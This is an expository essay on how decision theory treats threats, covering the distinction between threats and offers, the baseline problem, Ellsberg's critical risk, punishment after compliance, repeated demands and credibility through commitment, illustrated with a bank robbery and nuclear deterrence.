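# Threats and Expected Utility: When Is It Rational to Refuse?

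## What a threat is, and how expected utility describes one

A threat is an announcement by one agent that it will harm another unless the other does as it asks. Threats occur in robbery, blackmail, labour disputes, criminal law and nuclear strategy, and philosophers, economists and strategists have studied how their targets should respond. Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. Its standard method is to calculate how good giving in and refusing are on average, weighting each possible result by its probability, and to choose the better option. Many people also believe that one should never give in to threats. This rule often seems to conflict with the standard method, and much of the theory of threats is about whether it really does.

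### The parts and order of a threat

*Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a small example that has all the elements of a threat. Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money, and pressing it would cost her $500. She tells Bob that she will press it unless he sends her $1,000.

Alice is the threatener, the agent who announces a punishment for refusing a demand, and Bob is the target. The demand is the $1,000, and Bob can comply or refuse. The punishment for refusing is losing everything he owns. Some threateners also offer a reward for complying, but Alice offers only not to press the button.

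Alice first decides whether to threaten Bob and how much to threaten. Bob then complies or refuses. Finally, Alice presses the button or leaves it alone.

| What happens | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Bob complies, Alice leaves the button alone | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Bob refuses, Alice leaves the button alone | $10,000 | $10,000 |
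| Bob refuses, Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 |

(A fifth possibility is that Alice takes the money and presses anyway, which would cost her $500 and gain her nothing.) The order matters because Bob must choose before he sees Alice's last move. Once he has refused, pressing only makes her poorer, so he may well doubt that she would do it. For now, we can represent that doubt by the probability he gives to her pressing.

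### Utility and expected utility

Utility is a number that stands for how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose that Bob's utility rises in step with his money, one unit per dollar, that he trusts Alice to leave the button alone if he pays, and that he thinks there is a 25 percent chance she will press it if he doesn't. Then:

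- Comply: 1 × 9,000 = 9,000
- Refuse: (0.25 × 0) + (0.75 × 10,000) = 7,500

Complying has the higher expected utility. If Bob put the chance of punishment at 5 percent instead, the expected utility of refusing would be 9,500, and he should keep his money. Daniel Ellsberg used the term "critical risk" for the probability of punishment above which complying has the higher expected utility, which here lies somewhere between the two estimates.

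Utility need not track money. If losing everything means losing his home, Bob may count the loss of his last $1,000 as far worse than the loss of his first, which makes the punishment worse for him than a calculation in dollars would show. If he hates yielding to bullies, his utilities can reflect that too. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences among gambles meet four conditions will choose as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. The agent must be able to compare any two gambles (completeness). If it prefers A to B and B to C, it must prefer A to C (transitivity). Mixing the same third gamble into both A and B must not change which of them it prefers (independence). And if B lies between A and C in its preferences, some mixture of A and C must be exactly as good as B (continuity). These conditions require only consistency,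 so a generous person can meet them as easily as a selfish one. People often violate them in experiments, so the theory works better as a standard for choice than as a description of it.

### Promises, warnings and offers

Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, treats threats and promises as conditional moves. A threat pledges to harm an opponent who goes against one's wishes, and a promise pledges to benefit one who goes along with them. The threatener has to carry out the punishment only if the threat fails, whereas the promiser has to deliver the benefit if the promise succeeds. If Bob sends the $1,000, Alice's threat has cost her nothing. If she had promised him $1,000 to paint her house and he had painted it, she would be $1,000 poorer.

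A warning, such as "The ice is thin," reports harm that will come whatever the speaker now does. It is harder to tell from a threat when the speaker has arranged the harm, as in a case from *Blackmail and Other Forms of Arm-Twisting* (Katz 1993). Mildred and Abigail are actresses competing for the same part, and Mildred knows about Abigail's affairs. In one version, Mildred says she will tell Abigail's husband about the affairs unless Abigail skips the audition, which is plainly blackmail. In the other, Mildred posts the husband a letter about the affairs, timed to arrive during the audition, then phones Abigail to say it is on its way. Abigail stays home to intercept it and misses the audition.

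The phone call is only a warning in form, but Abigail still has to choose between losing the part and losing the secret. The difference is that Mildred has made her last move first, so Abigail no longer has to wonder whether Mildred would go through with it. Threats and warnings may differ morally even when both are false. Anderson argues in *On the Immorality of Threatening* that a believable bluff is likely to be more wrongful than a deliberately false warning about harm from some other source, and wrongful in a different way.

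Telling a threat from an offer is harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion gives the basic form of a threat as a claim that the speaker will bring about some consequence if and only if the listener does a certain thing. An ordinary offer has the same form. A robber in an alley could say "Your money or your life", and so could a company selling a life-saving drug.

*Coercive Offers* (Stevens 1988) distinguishes threats from offers by comparing each response with and without the proposal. An offer makes complying better and leaves refusing as it was, while a threat makes refusing worse and leaves complying as it was. A proposal that makes complying better and refusing worse, such as "do it and I'll give you $10, don't and I'll kill you", is a "throffer". Alice's proposal is a threat by this test. Sending her $1,000 leaves Bob with $9,000, as it would have if she had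 said nothing. Keeping his money would have left him with $10,000 for certain, but now it might leave him with nothing.

Stevens was repairing an earlier definition of Steiner's, on which a proposal is a threat only if the target prefers no proposal to complying, and complying to refusing. Under that definition, the target of a threat always does better to obey, by definition of the word. Stevens's counterexample is a man who threatens to scold someone unless they give him money. He is making a threat, but most people would sensibly keep their money and take the scolding.

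### The baseline problem

Stevens's test depends on what would have happened without the proposal, which can be specified in more than one way. Philosophers call this comparison point the baseline. Most modern discussion of it goes back to Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simplified version, Nozick held that P coerces Q when P, wanting to stop Q from doing something, announces a consequence that would make doing it less attractive to Q than not doing it, and Q believes this and holds back partly for that reason. On Nozick's account, then, a threat that the target defies is not coercion, though it is still a threat.

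A hard case helps compare the candidates. A child is drowning in a pond. A stranger on the bank tells the child's father, who can't swim, that he will wade in for $1,000.

Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which is enough for most purposes. People who keep their wallets normally come to no harm, so the robber is making a threat. People who don't pay for holidays normally don't get them, so the travel agent is making an offer. At the pond, the answer depends on which regularity one picks. Most people who see a child drowning within easy reach go in after it, and by that standard the stranger is threatening to make things worse. But strangers also normally do nothing for one another, and by that standard he is offering a service.

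Nozick himself raised a more serious problem. A slave owner beats his slave every morning, for reasons unrelated to anything the slave does. One day the owner proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does some task. Compared with the normal course of events, this proposal is an offer, because refusing leaves the slave no worse off than usual, but few people are satisfied with that conclusion.

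The normal baseline also misclassifies some proposals in the marketplace. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than they were used to being, but he has only made them a poorer offer. *Coercion* (2026), a course handout, explains that Harry Frankfurt therefore proposed a different baseline, which is what would happen without the proposer's intervention. On this baseline, the merchant is making an offer. So is the stranger at the pond, because without him the child drowns. Stevens shows that this baseline misclassifies other proposals. Without the parent's intervention there is no pocket money, so a parent who threatens to withhold it from a misbehaving child counts as making an offer. A magistrate who offers to drop a fine in return for a guilty plea counts as making a threat.

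**What morality requires.** Nozick responded to the slave case by adding a second baseline, what the proposer ought to do. The owner ought not to beat anyone, so his proposal is a threat. At the pond, anyone who can save a child just by getting his trousers wet ought to do it, so the stranger's proposal is also a threat. Alan Wertheimer developed the fullest version of this view. He holds that a threat proposes to leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be, often by violating her rights. Katz similarly describes the robber as offering to sell his victim something that already belongs to her. This also explains why a caterer may not demand 50% more an hour before the party, since the hostess already has a right to the agreed price. A merchant may raise his prices because his customers have no right to last week's prices.

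The moral baseline also has hard cases. Nozick described a drug supplier who usually sells an addict his dose for $20 but one day will hand it over only if the addict beats somebody up. If the supplier ought not to sell drugs at all, then withholding them leaves the addict no worse off than morality requires, so by the moral baseline the supplier has made no threat. Nozick thought he had made one, so he added a rule that when the normal and moral baselines differ, we should use the one the recipient prefers. Both cases then count as threats, because the slave prefers the moral baseline and the addict prefers the normal one.

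This gets the right answers, but it is hard to see why the recipient's preferences should count only when the baselines disagree. Michael Gorr argued that they should decide every case. But workers would prefer to be paid without working, so on Gorr's view an employer who says he will fire an idle worker seems to be making a coercive threat. Gorr himself accepted some odd results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, his account implies that if Jones disapproves of Smith's television watching and Smith offers to give it up for a fee, Smith is coercing Jones.

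Blackmail is the most awkward case for a moral baseline. It is legal to reveal a man's affairs to his wife and legal to ask him for $10,000, but, as Katz observes, it is a crime to ask for the money in exchange for silence. Stevens describes a blackmailer who knows that her victim tried to pervert the course of justice, which an honest citizen ought to report. If she says "pay me or I go to the police", she will be doing only what she should do anyway if he refuses, so the moral baseline counts her proposal as an offer to keep quiet, not a threat. Kiener, in *Coercion*, notes that some defenders of the moral approach also count a proposal as illegitimate when it ties a legitimate act unduly to a demand. That covers blackmail, but it does so through a judgment about which ties are undue, when the baseline was supposed to separate threats from offers.

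Another worry is practical. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, complains that if one must settle who has which rights before deciding whether anyone was coerced, then settling the rights already settles the dispute about coercion. A person who wants to refuse threats faces a similar problem. When firefighters strike, the union and the city may each believe the other owes it something, and each will then see itself as the target of a threat.

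One baseline for identifying a threat is what the other party would do if it did not think of the target as someone who responds to incentives. This baseline emerged from an online debate about how to define blackmail for decision theory. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes a similar baseline, a "default option", which might be whatever an agent would do if it were simply maximising its own utility. Alice's proposal is a threat because she would not spend $500 on destroying Bob's money if nothing could influence him.

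For decision theory this is the most promising of the three, because it picks out the harms that the other party prepares only because the target might give in, and a reputation for refusing could prevent those harms. But it does badly on some of the old cases. The slave owner would beat his slave regardless, so his proposal again counts as an offer. The drug supplier would not sell to a customer who couldn't respond to incentives, at $20 or any other price, so his new demand also counts as an offer. At the pond, the classification depends on the stranger's character, even though the father hears the same words either way. The demand is a threat if the stranger is a decent man who would have gone in for free but saw a chance to make some money, and an offer if he cares nothing for the child and would have walked on.

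This definition also gives odd results for some laws. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes a state that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency. If an egoist would by default walk past, the punishment is technically extortion, even though most people are better off with such a law and regard it as legitimate. Someone who resolved to defy every threat under this definition would have to defy that law too.

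### Identical payoffs, different labels

Bob's expected-utility calculation needs no baseline. Suppose Alice has no button, but lightning has started a fire beside the box where Bob keeps his $10,000, and he thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the money will burn. Alice has an extinguisher and will use it for $1,000. If Bob pays, he has $9,000. If he declines, his expected holding is (0.25 × 0) + (0.75 × 10,000) = $7,500. These numbers are the same as in the button case, so the calculation again favors paying. More generally, according to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over the gains from trade, since in each case the parties haggle over a payment that leaves both better off than the worst outcome.

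Whether something is a threat matters to an expected utility calculation only if it changes a probability or a utility. If paying Alice to leave her button alone would lead other people to build buttons, the calculation should count that against paying. Paying her to put out a fire started by lightning has no similar effect, because it doesn't make lightning more likely.

Suppose instead that Bob wants to follow a rule of refusing threats and accepting trades, and to be known for it. Alice has little reason to threaten someone who won't pay, while the fire starts regardless of how Bob would respond. If he refused in both situations, he would give up an expected $1,500 at every fire, and if he paid in both, he would invite threats. But to follow the rule he has to know which situation he is in, and his own payoffs are the same in both.

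### Threats that look like offers

Once a target sorts proposals this way, a threatener has a reason to get its proposal into the other category. One method is to make the starting point worse. Slantchev recommends something similar to a state that wants to make an opponent act. The state should choose a status quo unpleasant enough that relief from it becomes a reward for compliance. Zimmerman discusses a dictator who takes away all his subjects' civil liberties and then returns them piece by piece in exchange for disagreeable work. Each exchange, taken alone, leaves the subjects better off than they were just before it.

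Changing one's own preferences is a stranger method and harder to detect. Suppose Alice could make herself enjoy destroying Bob's money so much that it would be worth $600 to her. Pressing the button still costs $500, so she would now press it even if Bob could not respond. The no-influence baseline therefore leaves Bob with $0. If he pays Alice $1,000 not to press the button, he keeps $9,000. Alice gains too, because she collects $1,000 and gives up a pleasure worth $100 after costs. Her proposal looks like a trade because both do better than the baseline.

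The natural reply is to set the baseline earlier. Alice acquired her new taste because she expected Bob to pay. If she had thought nothing could influence him, she would not have bothered, and he would have kept his money. Judged from before the change, her whole plan is a threat. By the same reasoning, the dictator is making a threat, and so is Alice if she lights the fire herself before turning up with the extinguisher. Zimmerman also takes history into account. For him, a man who throws someone into the water and then sells him a rescue is coercing him, while a passer-by who names the same price is only exploiting him. He also imagines two prosecutors who each charge a suspect with heroin trafficking and then offer a plea to a lesser charge. One brought the trafficking charge because he thought he could prove it. The other had a weak case and brought it to frighten the suspect into a deal.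 Zimmerman counts only the second prosecutor's offer as coercive, because of what he was trying to do when he filed the charge.

Moving the baseline back helps only a target who knows the threatener's history. An Alice who has always been spiteful and an Alice who made herself spiteful for profit will press the button under the same conditions. Bob's refusal costs him $10,000 either way, but only the second Alice would have stayed away if she had known in advance that he would refuse. It is also unclear how far back to go. If Alice's parents raised her to be spiteful because they had noticed that spiteful people get paid, her proposal is hard to classify as a threat or an offer, because she didn't choose the trait but her parents chose it with people like Bob in mind.

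Because of difficulties like these, one participant in the online debate suspected that "blackmail" names the feeling that one ought not to cooperate, rather than a feature of the decision problem. On this view, the feeling comes from a calculation that people perform without understanding it. If that is right, "don't give in to threats" doesn't help someone who doesn't yet know what to do, because recognising a proposal as a threat involves judging that one should refuse it.

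## When giving in has the higher expected utility

Whether or not Alice's proposal counts as a threat, Bob has to choose between paying and refusing. Daniel Ellsberg worked out a general way to compare the two responses in the late 1950s, when he was an economist at Harvard and a consultant to the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded by the U.S. Air Force. In March 1959 he gave six public lectures in Boston called "The Art of Coercion". One of his examples in the first lecture was a recent bank robbery.

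### The bank teller

In December 1958 an elderly woman walked into a New York bank, put a glass of colourless liquid on the ledge and passed the teller a note. She had written that the glass held acid and that she would throw it in his face unless he filled a bag with fives, tens and twenties. The teller gave her $3,420.

Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, the printed version of that lecture, gives the victim two choices, to resist or comply, and the threatener two, to punish or to accept the victim's answer. Casselman, in *Daniel Ellsberg and the Science of Extortion*, illustrates the model with numbers. The teller loses 0 if he refuses and the woman goes away, 20 if he hands over the money, and 100 if he refuses and she throws the acid. Let p be the probability that she throws it after a refusal. Then:

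- Expected loss from complying: 20
- Expected loss from refusing: (p × 100) + ((1 − p) × 0) = 100p

The two are equal when p is 20/100, or 1/5, which is the critical risk. The teller should comply if he thinks the chance of acid is above 1/5 and refuse if he thinks it is below. In general, the critical risk is the loss from complying divided by the loss from the punishment. For Bob it was $1,000 divided by $10,000, or 1/10.

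The 0 and the 100 only fix the scale, so all the information about the teller is in the 20. It means that he would be indifferent between handing over the money for certain and taking a one-in-five chance of acid in the face. He learns nothing new about his preferences from the critical risk, because he supplied them himself, but he now knows to ask whether the chance of punishment is above or below one in five.

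A threatener can lower the critical risk by demanding less or by threatening something worse. If the teller lost only 5 by handing over the money, he should comply at any risk above 1/20. Tim Harford points out in *The art of blackmail* (2013, republished by InvestSMART) that bank tellers have little to lose by complying, since the money isn't theirs. Other robbers of the period succeeded with very weak threats. One persuaded a teller that a comb in his waistband was a gun, and another got away with $5,000 by waving what looked like a grenade, which he could hardly have set off without killing himself. The bank lost more than the teller did, and banks began installing locks and other systems that their staff could not override, which left tellers unable to comply by opening the safe.

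Police arrested the woman during a later robbery and found that her glass held tap water. Her first glass was probably harmless too, in which case the teller could have refused and lost nothing. But that doesn't make his choice a mistake, because the expected utility of a choice depends on what the agent has reason to believe when he makes it, and the teller could not tell water from acid.

### Punishment after giving in

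The figure of 1/5 assumes that the teller is safe once he pays. A threatener might take the money and throw the acid anyway, or somebody else might reward the teller for one response or the other. A more general model needs a few more letters:

- c is the cost of complying, and L is the loss from the punishment.
- p is the probability of the punishment after refusing, and q is its probability after complying.
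- R is a reward for complying, which arrives with probability r.
- S is a reward for refusing, which arrives with probability s.

Suppose that gains and losses simply add up, so that a target who pays and suffers the punishment anyway loses c + L. The expected utilities are then:

- Comply: −c − qL + rR
- Refuse: −pL + sS

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that complying is better when

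(p − q)L + rR − sS > c.

If there are no rewards and complying is perfectly safe, this reduces to Ellsberg's condition, pL > c. The table covers three sets of beliefs the teller might have, with c = 20 and L = 100.

| What the teller believes | Expected loss from complying | Expected loss from refusing | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% chance of acid if he refuses, none if he complies | 20 | 30 | Comply |
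| 30% chance of acid if he refuses, 15% if he complies | 20 + 15 = 35 | 30 | Refuse |
| 30% chance of acid if he refuses, none if he complies, and an even chance that the bank gives him a bonus worth 30 for refusing | 20 | 30 − 15 = 15 | Refuse |

The chance of acid after a refusal is 30 percent in every row, well above 1/5, but complying is better only in the top row. A target who considers only how likely the threat is to be carried out after a refusal will therefore sometimes get the wrong answer.

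Losses don't always add. If Bob pays Alice $1,000 and she presses the button anyway, he loses $10,000 in total, not $11,000, because the button can destroy only what he has left. When the punishment works this way and there are no rewards, the condition for complying becomes (p − q)L > (1 − q)c, which makes complying slightly more attractive. With the teller's numbers from the middle row, the left side is 15 and the right side is 17, so refusing would still be better.

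The condition depends on the probabilities p and q only through their difference, because the target can't avoid a risk he runs whether he complies or refuses. If the woman is 90 percent likely to throw the acid whether or not he pays, the threat gives him no reason to pay, and he should keep the money, however much harm the acid would do. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, a study of how states threaten each other, quotes the fool in *King Lear*, who complains of being whipped for telling the truth, for lying and for saying nothing. Since he can't avoid the whip, he says what he likes. The difference can also be negative. An analysis from Defense Priorities notes that a state facing an unconditional threat may be more vulnerable if it complies. This could happen if the demand was for its weapons. In that case q is higher than p, and the risk of punishment is a reason to refuse.

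Pauly argues that threateners often neglect q. He describes an "assurance dilemma", in which the steps that make a threat more believable also make the promise not to punish compliance less believable. Suppose the woman at the counter starts shouting and waving the glass. The teller may raise his estimate of p from 0.3 to 0.5, but someone so agitated might well throw the acid at a teller who pays, so he may also raise q from 0 to 0.35. The difference between p and q then falls from 0.3 to 0.15, so he now does better to refuse, even though she is more frightening than before.

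States have their own reasons to punish a target that has complied. They often make several demands at once, so a government that gives in on one can still be punished over the others. Several states may each be able to punish it, and satisfying one may not satisfy the rest. Pauly suggests that coercing states tie each punishment to its own demand and show that they control allies who might act alone.

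The assurance doesn't have to be perfect. With p at 0.3, c at 20 and L at 100, the teller should comply as long as q is below 0.1. If the punishment were twice as bad, that limit would rise to 0.2. This fits Pauly's observation that targets accept a larger risk of being hurt anyway to avoid a more severe punishment.

Pauly cites estimates that American threats have succeeded only 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, depending on how one counts, as evidence that something often goes wrong with threats. We can't tell from these figures whether the targets were right to refuse, since a target can defy a threat and regret it. The figures may also understate how well threats work, because when a government gives way at a quiet hint, no one needs to issue an ultimatum. Pauly's direct evidence for the assurance dilemma comes from four cases of bargaining over nuclear programmes, in South Africa, Iraq,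 Libya and Iran.

### The same arithmetic in nuclear deterrence

Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, had already applied the idea of punishment after compliance to nuclear deterrence. In the Cold War, each superpower threatened to retaliate if the other launched a nuclear attack. The Soviet Union could comply with the American threat by not attacking, but it might then suffer an American first strike anyway. Ellsberg asked how likely that strike would have to seem before the Soviet Union preferred to refuse and attack.

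Suppose peace has a loss of 0. Let a be the Soviet loss from striking first and taking the American retaliation, and let b be the loss from waiting and then taking an American first strike. Ellsberg thought b was typically larger than a. If q is the Soviet estimate of the chance of an American strike, waiting has an expected loss of qb and striking has a loss of a, so the Soviet Union does better to strike once q exceeds a/b. Ellsberg also called this threshold a critical risk, his term for any probability that leaves an agent indifferent between two choices. A probability above the critical risk favours giving in for the bank teller, but defying the threat for the Soviet Union.

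So even if both sides knew that any nuclear war would be far worse than peace, deterrence could fail if one of them became sufficiently afraid that the other would attack. Ellsberg based the paper on a lecture, which the Harvard Crimson reported under the headline *Atomic War Possible In Spite of Danger, Ellsberg Asserts*.

The paper then considers a proposal to station American missiles in Europe at fixed, unprotected sites. These missiles would add little to the threat of retaliation, because Soviet forces could destroy most of them in a surprise attack, but they would add a great deal to an American first strike. In an invented example, a rises from 60 to 62 while b rises from 80 to 124. The critical risk then falls from 3/4 to 1/2, so a much weaker suspicion of an American attack would make a Soviet one preferable. The missiles would also make striking first more attractive to the United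 States, which might increase that suspicion. Ellsberg preferred weapons that could survive an attack without adding much to a first strike, such as missiles on submarines. These bring a closer to b. If the two were equal, the Soviet Union would have no reason to strike even if it were certain that the Americans were about to.

He did not think such numbers were precise, and he called the framework at most "a machine for asking useful questions". It was useful in the missile example because it included q, which planners who looked only at the size of the retaliation had left out.

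### When one payment leads to another

So far c has been the cost of meeting a single demand, but people who pay often face further demands. Suppose a gang threatens to burn down a shop, which would cost the owner 100, unless he pays 20, and each payment has an even chance of bringing another demand for the same amount. If he keeps paying, his expected cost is 20 + 10 + 5 + ... = 40. So c should be 40 rather than 20, which raises the critical risk from 1/5 to 2/5. In general, if each payment has a chance m of bringing another demand, the expected cost is 20/(1 − m). When m is 0.8, this equals the 100 he would lose if the shop burned. If m is higher, he does better to refuse even if he is certain that the gang will burn the shop.

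This assumes that refusing ends the matter, whether or not the gang burns the shop. If the gang would come back even after a refusal, the demands that would follow either response cancel out, just as the shared part of the punishment did. Only the extra demands that result from paying should count towards c.

Demands can become larger as well as more frequent. Hwang (2025), in *Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information and Risk Preference*, models two parties who bargain forever. In each period one makes an offer, which the other accepts or vetoes. A veto leaves both with nothing for that period. The proposer doesn't know the least the other party would accept. If she accepts a poor offer, he learns that she is weak and from then on offers her exactly her minimum, which leaves her no better off than a veto would. If she vetoes it, he may take her for a tougher bargainer and offer more.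 She should therefore accept a poor first offer only if it compensates her for the better terms she might have had later. Hwang suggests that this is why brinkmanship, or threatening a disaster that would hurt both sides, so often fails.

The model fits a union that faces the same employer every year much better than it fits a teller who will never see the robber again. But even when a target meets each threatener only once, other people may learn that the target gave in, and c should also include any threats this encourages from them.

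In *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, Shavell and Spier (2002) found a case in which repeated demands make complying safer. The threatener can't bind himself to anything and would gain by carrying out the threat, like a blackmailer with a secret that a newspaper would buy. If everyone knows which round is the last, the blackmailer will sell the secret in that round whatever the victim does, so the victim won't pay then. With no later payment to wait for, the blackmailer would also sell in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round, so he sells the secret and the victim pays nothing. If there is no last round, the victim can pay a little at a time indefinitely, and the blackmailer keeps quiet because he expects more. Further demands raise c, but they also keep q low. If the victim pays everything at once, hoping to be rid of the blackmailer, the blackmailer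 no longer has a reason to stay silent.

### When the target has no number for the risk

The teller had a few seconds to judge the threat from a note and a glass, and he probably couldn't have said whether the chance of acid was 10 percent or 40. *Between Worlds*, an essay on Ellsberg's work (Moscati and Zappia, 2024), describes the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, where the decision maker knows the probabilities, as in roulette, and uncertainty, where she doesn't. Most threats involve uncertainty in this sense.

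The teller can sometimes decide without knowing the exact value of p, because he only needs to know whether it is above or below 1/5. If he is sure that the chance of acid is between 30 and 60 percent, and that paying will make him safe, he should comply. The difficulty arises when the range he finds plausible includes 1/5.

The usual answer is that he should settle on a best estimate and calculate with that. Ellsberg's best-known example among economists makes this answer look less obvious. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another holds 100 balls, red and black in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the known urn, whether the winning color is red or black. No estimate can explain both preferences, because if red has less than an even chance in the unknown urn, black must have more. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that many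 reasonable people choose this way deliberately and follow a definite rule, acting as if the worst outcomes were somewhat likelier than their best estimates imply.

One simple version of such a rule averages the best estimate and the worst plausible one. Say the teller's best estimate of p is 15 percent, but he thinks it could be as high as 50 percent. His best estimate gives refusing an expected loss of 15, which is less than the 20 he would lose by complying, so he should refuse. The cautious rule sets p at 32.5 percent, which raises the expected loss from refusing to 32.5, so he should comply.

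Cautious people should give in to threats more often if they are unsure only about what happens after a refusal. But suppose the teller is also unsure what the woman will do once she has the money. His best guess is that she will leave, but he thinks the chance that she throws the acid anyway could be as high as 40 percent. By the same rule, q counts as 20 percent and the expected loss from complying rises to 40, so refusing is again the better choice. Caution counts against the response with the more alarming unknowns, and with a stranger that may well be compliance.

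Not everyone accepts that rational people may choose by a rule like this. A defender of expected utility can reply that the teller has to do something, and that if he pays he is treating the risk as above 1/5, so he may as well ask himself whether he believes that. The urn example shows that many thoughtful people don't want to follow this reasoning even after considering it, but it doesn't refute the reasoning.

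### No general answer for a single threat

For a single threat, whether expected utility theory recommends giving in depends on the probabilities as well as the payoffs. The rule of giving in whenever the demand is smaller than the punishment ignores those probabilities. Never giving in would be right only if c were always at least as large as (p − q)L + rR − sS, but c is smaller in the top row of the teller's table, which is an ordinary case. Ellsberg concluded that successful blackmail is an art that logic alone can't settle, because the payoffs and risks are subjective estimates.

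People who think one should refuse threats usually have considerations in mind that this calculation omits. The expected-utility model treats p and q as fixed, like the chance of rain, but a threatener decides whether to carry out the punishment and considers what she would lose by doing so. *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD*, a later paper on nuclear crises, gave critical risk a firmer basis by modelling a crisis as a game in which the sides take turns and have incomplete information. The expected-utility model also begins after the threat has been made, when refusing can no longer prevent it. Later sections drop both assumptions. They also discuss threatened punishments so severe that even a tiny difference between p and q would outweigh any ordinary loss from complying.

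## Whether the threatener would carry it out

Bob guessed there was a 25 percent chance that Alice would press her button if he refused. He could have asked why she would, since pressing it then would only make her poorer. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Schelling (1980) observes that the maker of such a threat has no incentive to carry it out "either before the event or after". Alice benefits only from Bob's belief that she would press the button.

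A threat is open to doubt when the threatener would rather not carry it out, as with a long strike over a few cents an hour. Other threats don't have this problem. A firm that says it will match a rival's price cut may only be describing its best response to that cut.

### Solving the game from the end

Backward induction is a way of solving a game whose players move in turn. It starts with the last decision, works out what the player making it would choose, treats that choice as settled, and then moves back one step. In Alice's case:

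- **Alice's last move.** If Bob has refused, she ends with $9,500 by pressing and $10,000 by leaving the button alone, so she leaves it alone. If he has paid, she also does better not to press.
- **Bob's move.** He expects no punishment either way, so he compares $9,000 from paying with $10,000 from refusing, and refuses.
- **Alice's first move.** A threat would leave her with $10,000, which she has already, so she has no reason to make one.

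The probability of punishment that Bob put at 25 percent is therefore zero, which is below his critical risk of 1/10.

Another pair of plans looks stable. Suppose Alice plans to press if Bob refuses, and Bob plans to pay. Neither could gain by changing plans alone. Bob would lose everything by refusing, and Alice's plan does her no harm because she never has to act on it. Game theorists call such a pair a Nash equilibrium. But this one depends on Bob expecting Alice to press if he refuses, even though she wouldn't want to at that point.

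A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes empty threats of this kind. It is a set of plans, one for each player, that form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including the whole game. A subgame is any part of the game that starts at a single decision point and includes everything that could follow. In the subgame after Bob refuses, only Alice has a choice, and pressing is her worse option. Reinhard Selten introduced the idea in 1965, according to Econlib.

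A threat can be credible even if the threatener would lose a lot by carrying it out, as long as it would lose more by not doing so. Slantchev shows this with a simplified version of the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States blockades Cuba and the Soviet Union can stop its ships or run the blockade. If the ships stop, the United States gains 2 and the Soviet Union loses 2. If they run it, the United States can fight, in which case each side loses 10, or let them pass and lose 15 in standing. It would fight, so the Soviet Union does better to stop. An immediate American attack would have turned out worse. Slantchev assumes that the Soviet Union would lose 15 by not responding and only 10 by fighting back, so it would fight back.

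Bob's argument for refusing requires him to know Alice's payoffs and to know that she will act on them when her turn comes. For Alice to foresee his refusal and keep quiet, she must also know that he knows both things. The spiteful version of Alice, who would get $600 worth of pleasure from ruining him, would press the button. If Bob isn't sure which Alice he is facing, he should pay when p, his probability that she is the spiteful one, is above 1/10.

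Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, recommends that in all games of this kind a player put a probability on every later choice, including choices that would be mistakes, and reason backwards from those probabilities. On this view the bank teller was right to ask how likely the robber was to throw the acid. The robber had little to gain by throwing it in front of about ninety customers, and, as Casselman notes of blackmailers in general, punishing a refusal could have brought her a much heavier penalty. But the teller could not know whether the robber cared.

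### Making a threat believable

A threatener who understands this will try to change her own incentives, or the target's view of them, before she makes the demand. Ellsberg listed four ways to do this: she can bind herself irrevocably, put up a forfeit, leave the target unsure what it would be rational for her to do, or appear irrational, though he added that Hitler actually was irrational.

Alice could put up a forfeit by signing a contract to pay a friend $600 if Bob refuses and she doesn't press. After a refusal, she would have $9,500 if she pressed and $9,400 if she didn't, so she would press. Bob should therefore pay, and Alice would then owe her friend nothing.

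However, if Bob refuses anyway, Alice can offer her friend $100 to tear up the contract. She would have $9,900 instead of $9,500, and the friend would have $100 instead of nothing. If Bob foresees this, he will refuse. Schelling therefore wants the third party to be hard to reach or unwilling to bargain. Alice could make the same promise to so many people that buying them all out would cost too much, or to an institution that depends on its reputation for never renegotiating.

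She could also hand the decision to an agent who is paid only for carrying out the threat and loses nothing by doing so. Schelling's example is a car insurer, which can threaten to sue over an accident more convincingly than a driver can because it has to protect its reputation for future cases.

A threatener binds itself irrevocably by removing its own option of backing down. Schelling compares this to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which concerns who was last able to prevent an accident. A driver who speeds up until he can't stop leaves that chance to the other driver, who has to give way if he realises what has happened. On Slantchev's account, American troops in Western Europe served a similar purpose during the Cold War. They were too few to defeat the Soviet army, but the Soviets couldn't have invaded without killing thousands of them, and an American president could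 hardly have stayed out of the war after that.

Slantchev also calculates the value of such a step in a crisis where two states choose whether to escalate, neither knowing the other's choice. A state that escalates alone gains 1 and the other loses 1. If both escalate, each loses 5, and if neither does, both get 0. In one equilibrium, each state escalates a fifth of the time and loses 0.2 on average. If one state first destroys its own means of retreat in full view of the other, its opponent loses 1 by backing down or 5 by escalating. The opponent therefore backs down and the committed state gains 1, provided the opponent hasn't made the same commitment.

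The target also has to know about the commitment. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a device that will automatically destroy the world after a nuclear attack, but fails to tell the Americans. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, did claim publicly that his rockets would fly automatically if fighting broke out over Berlin. A truly automatic response would be believable, but false alarms would also trigger it.

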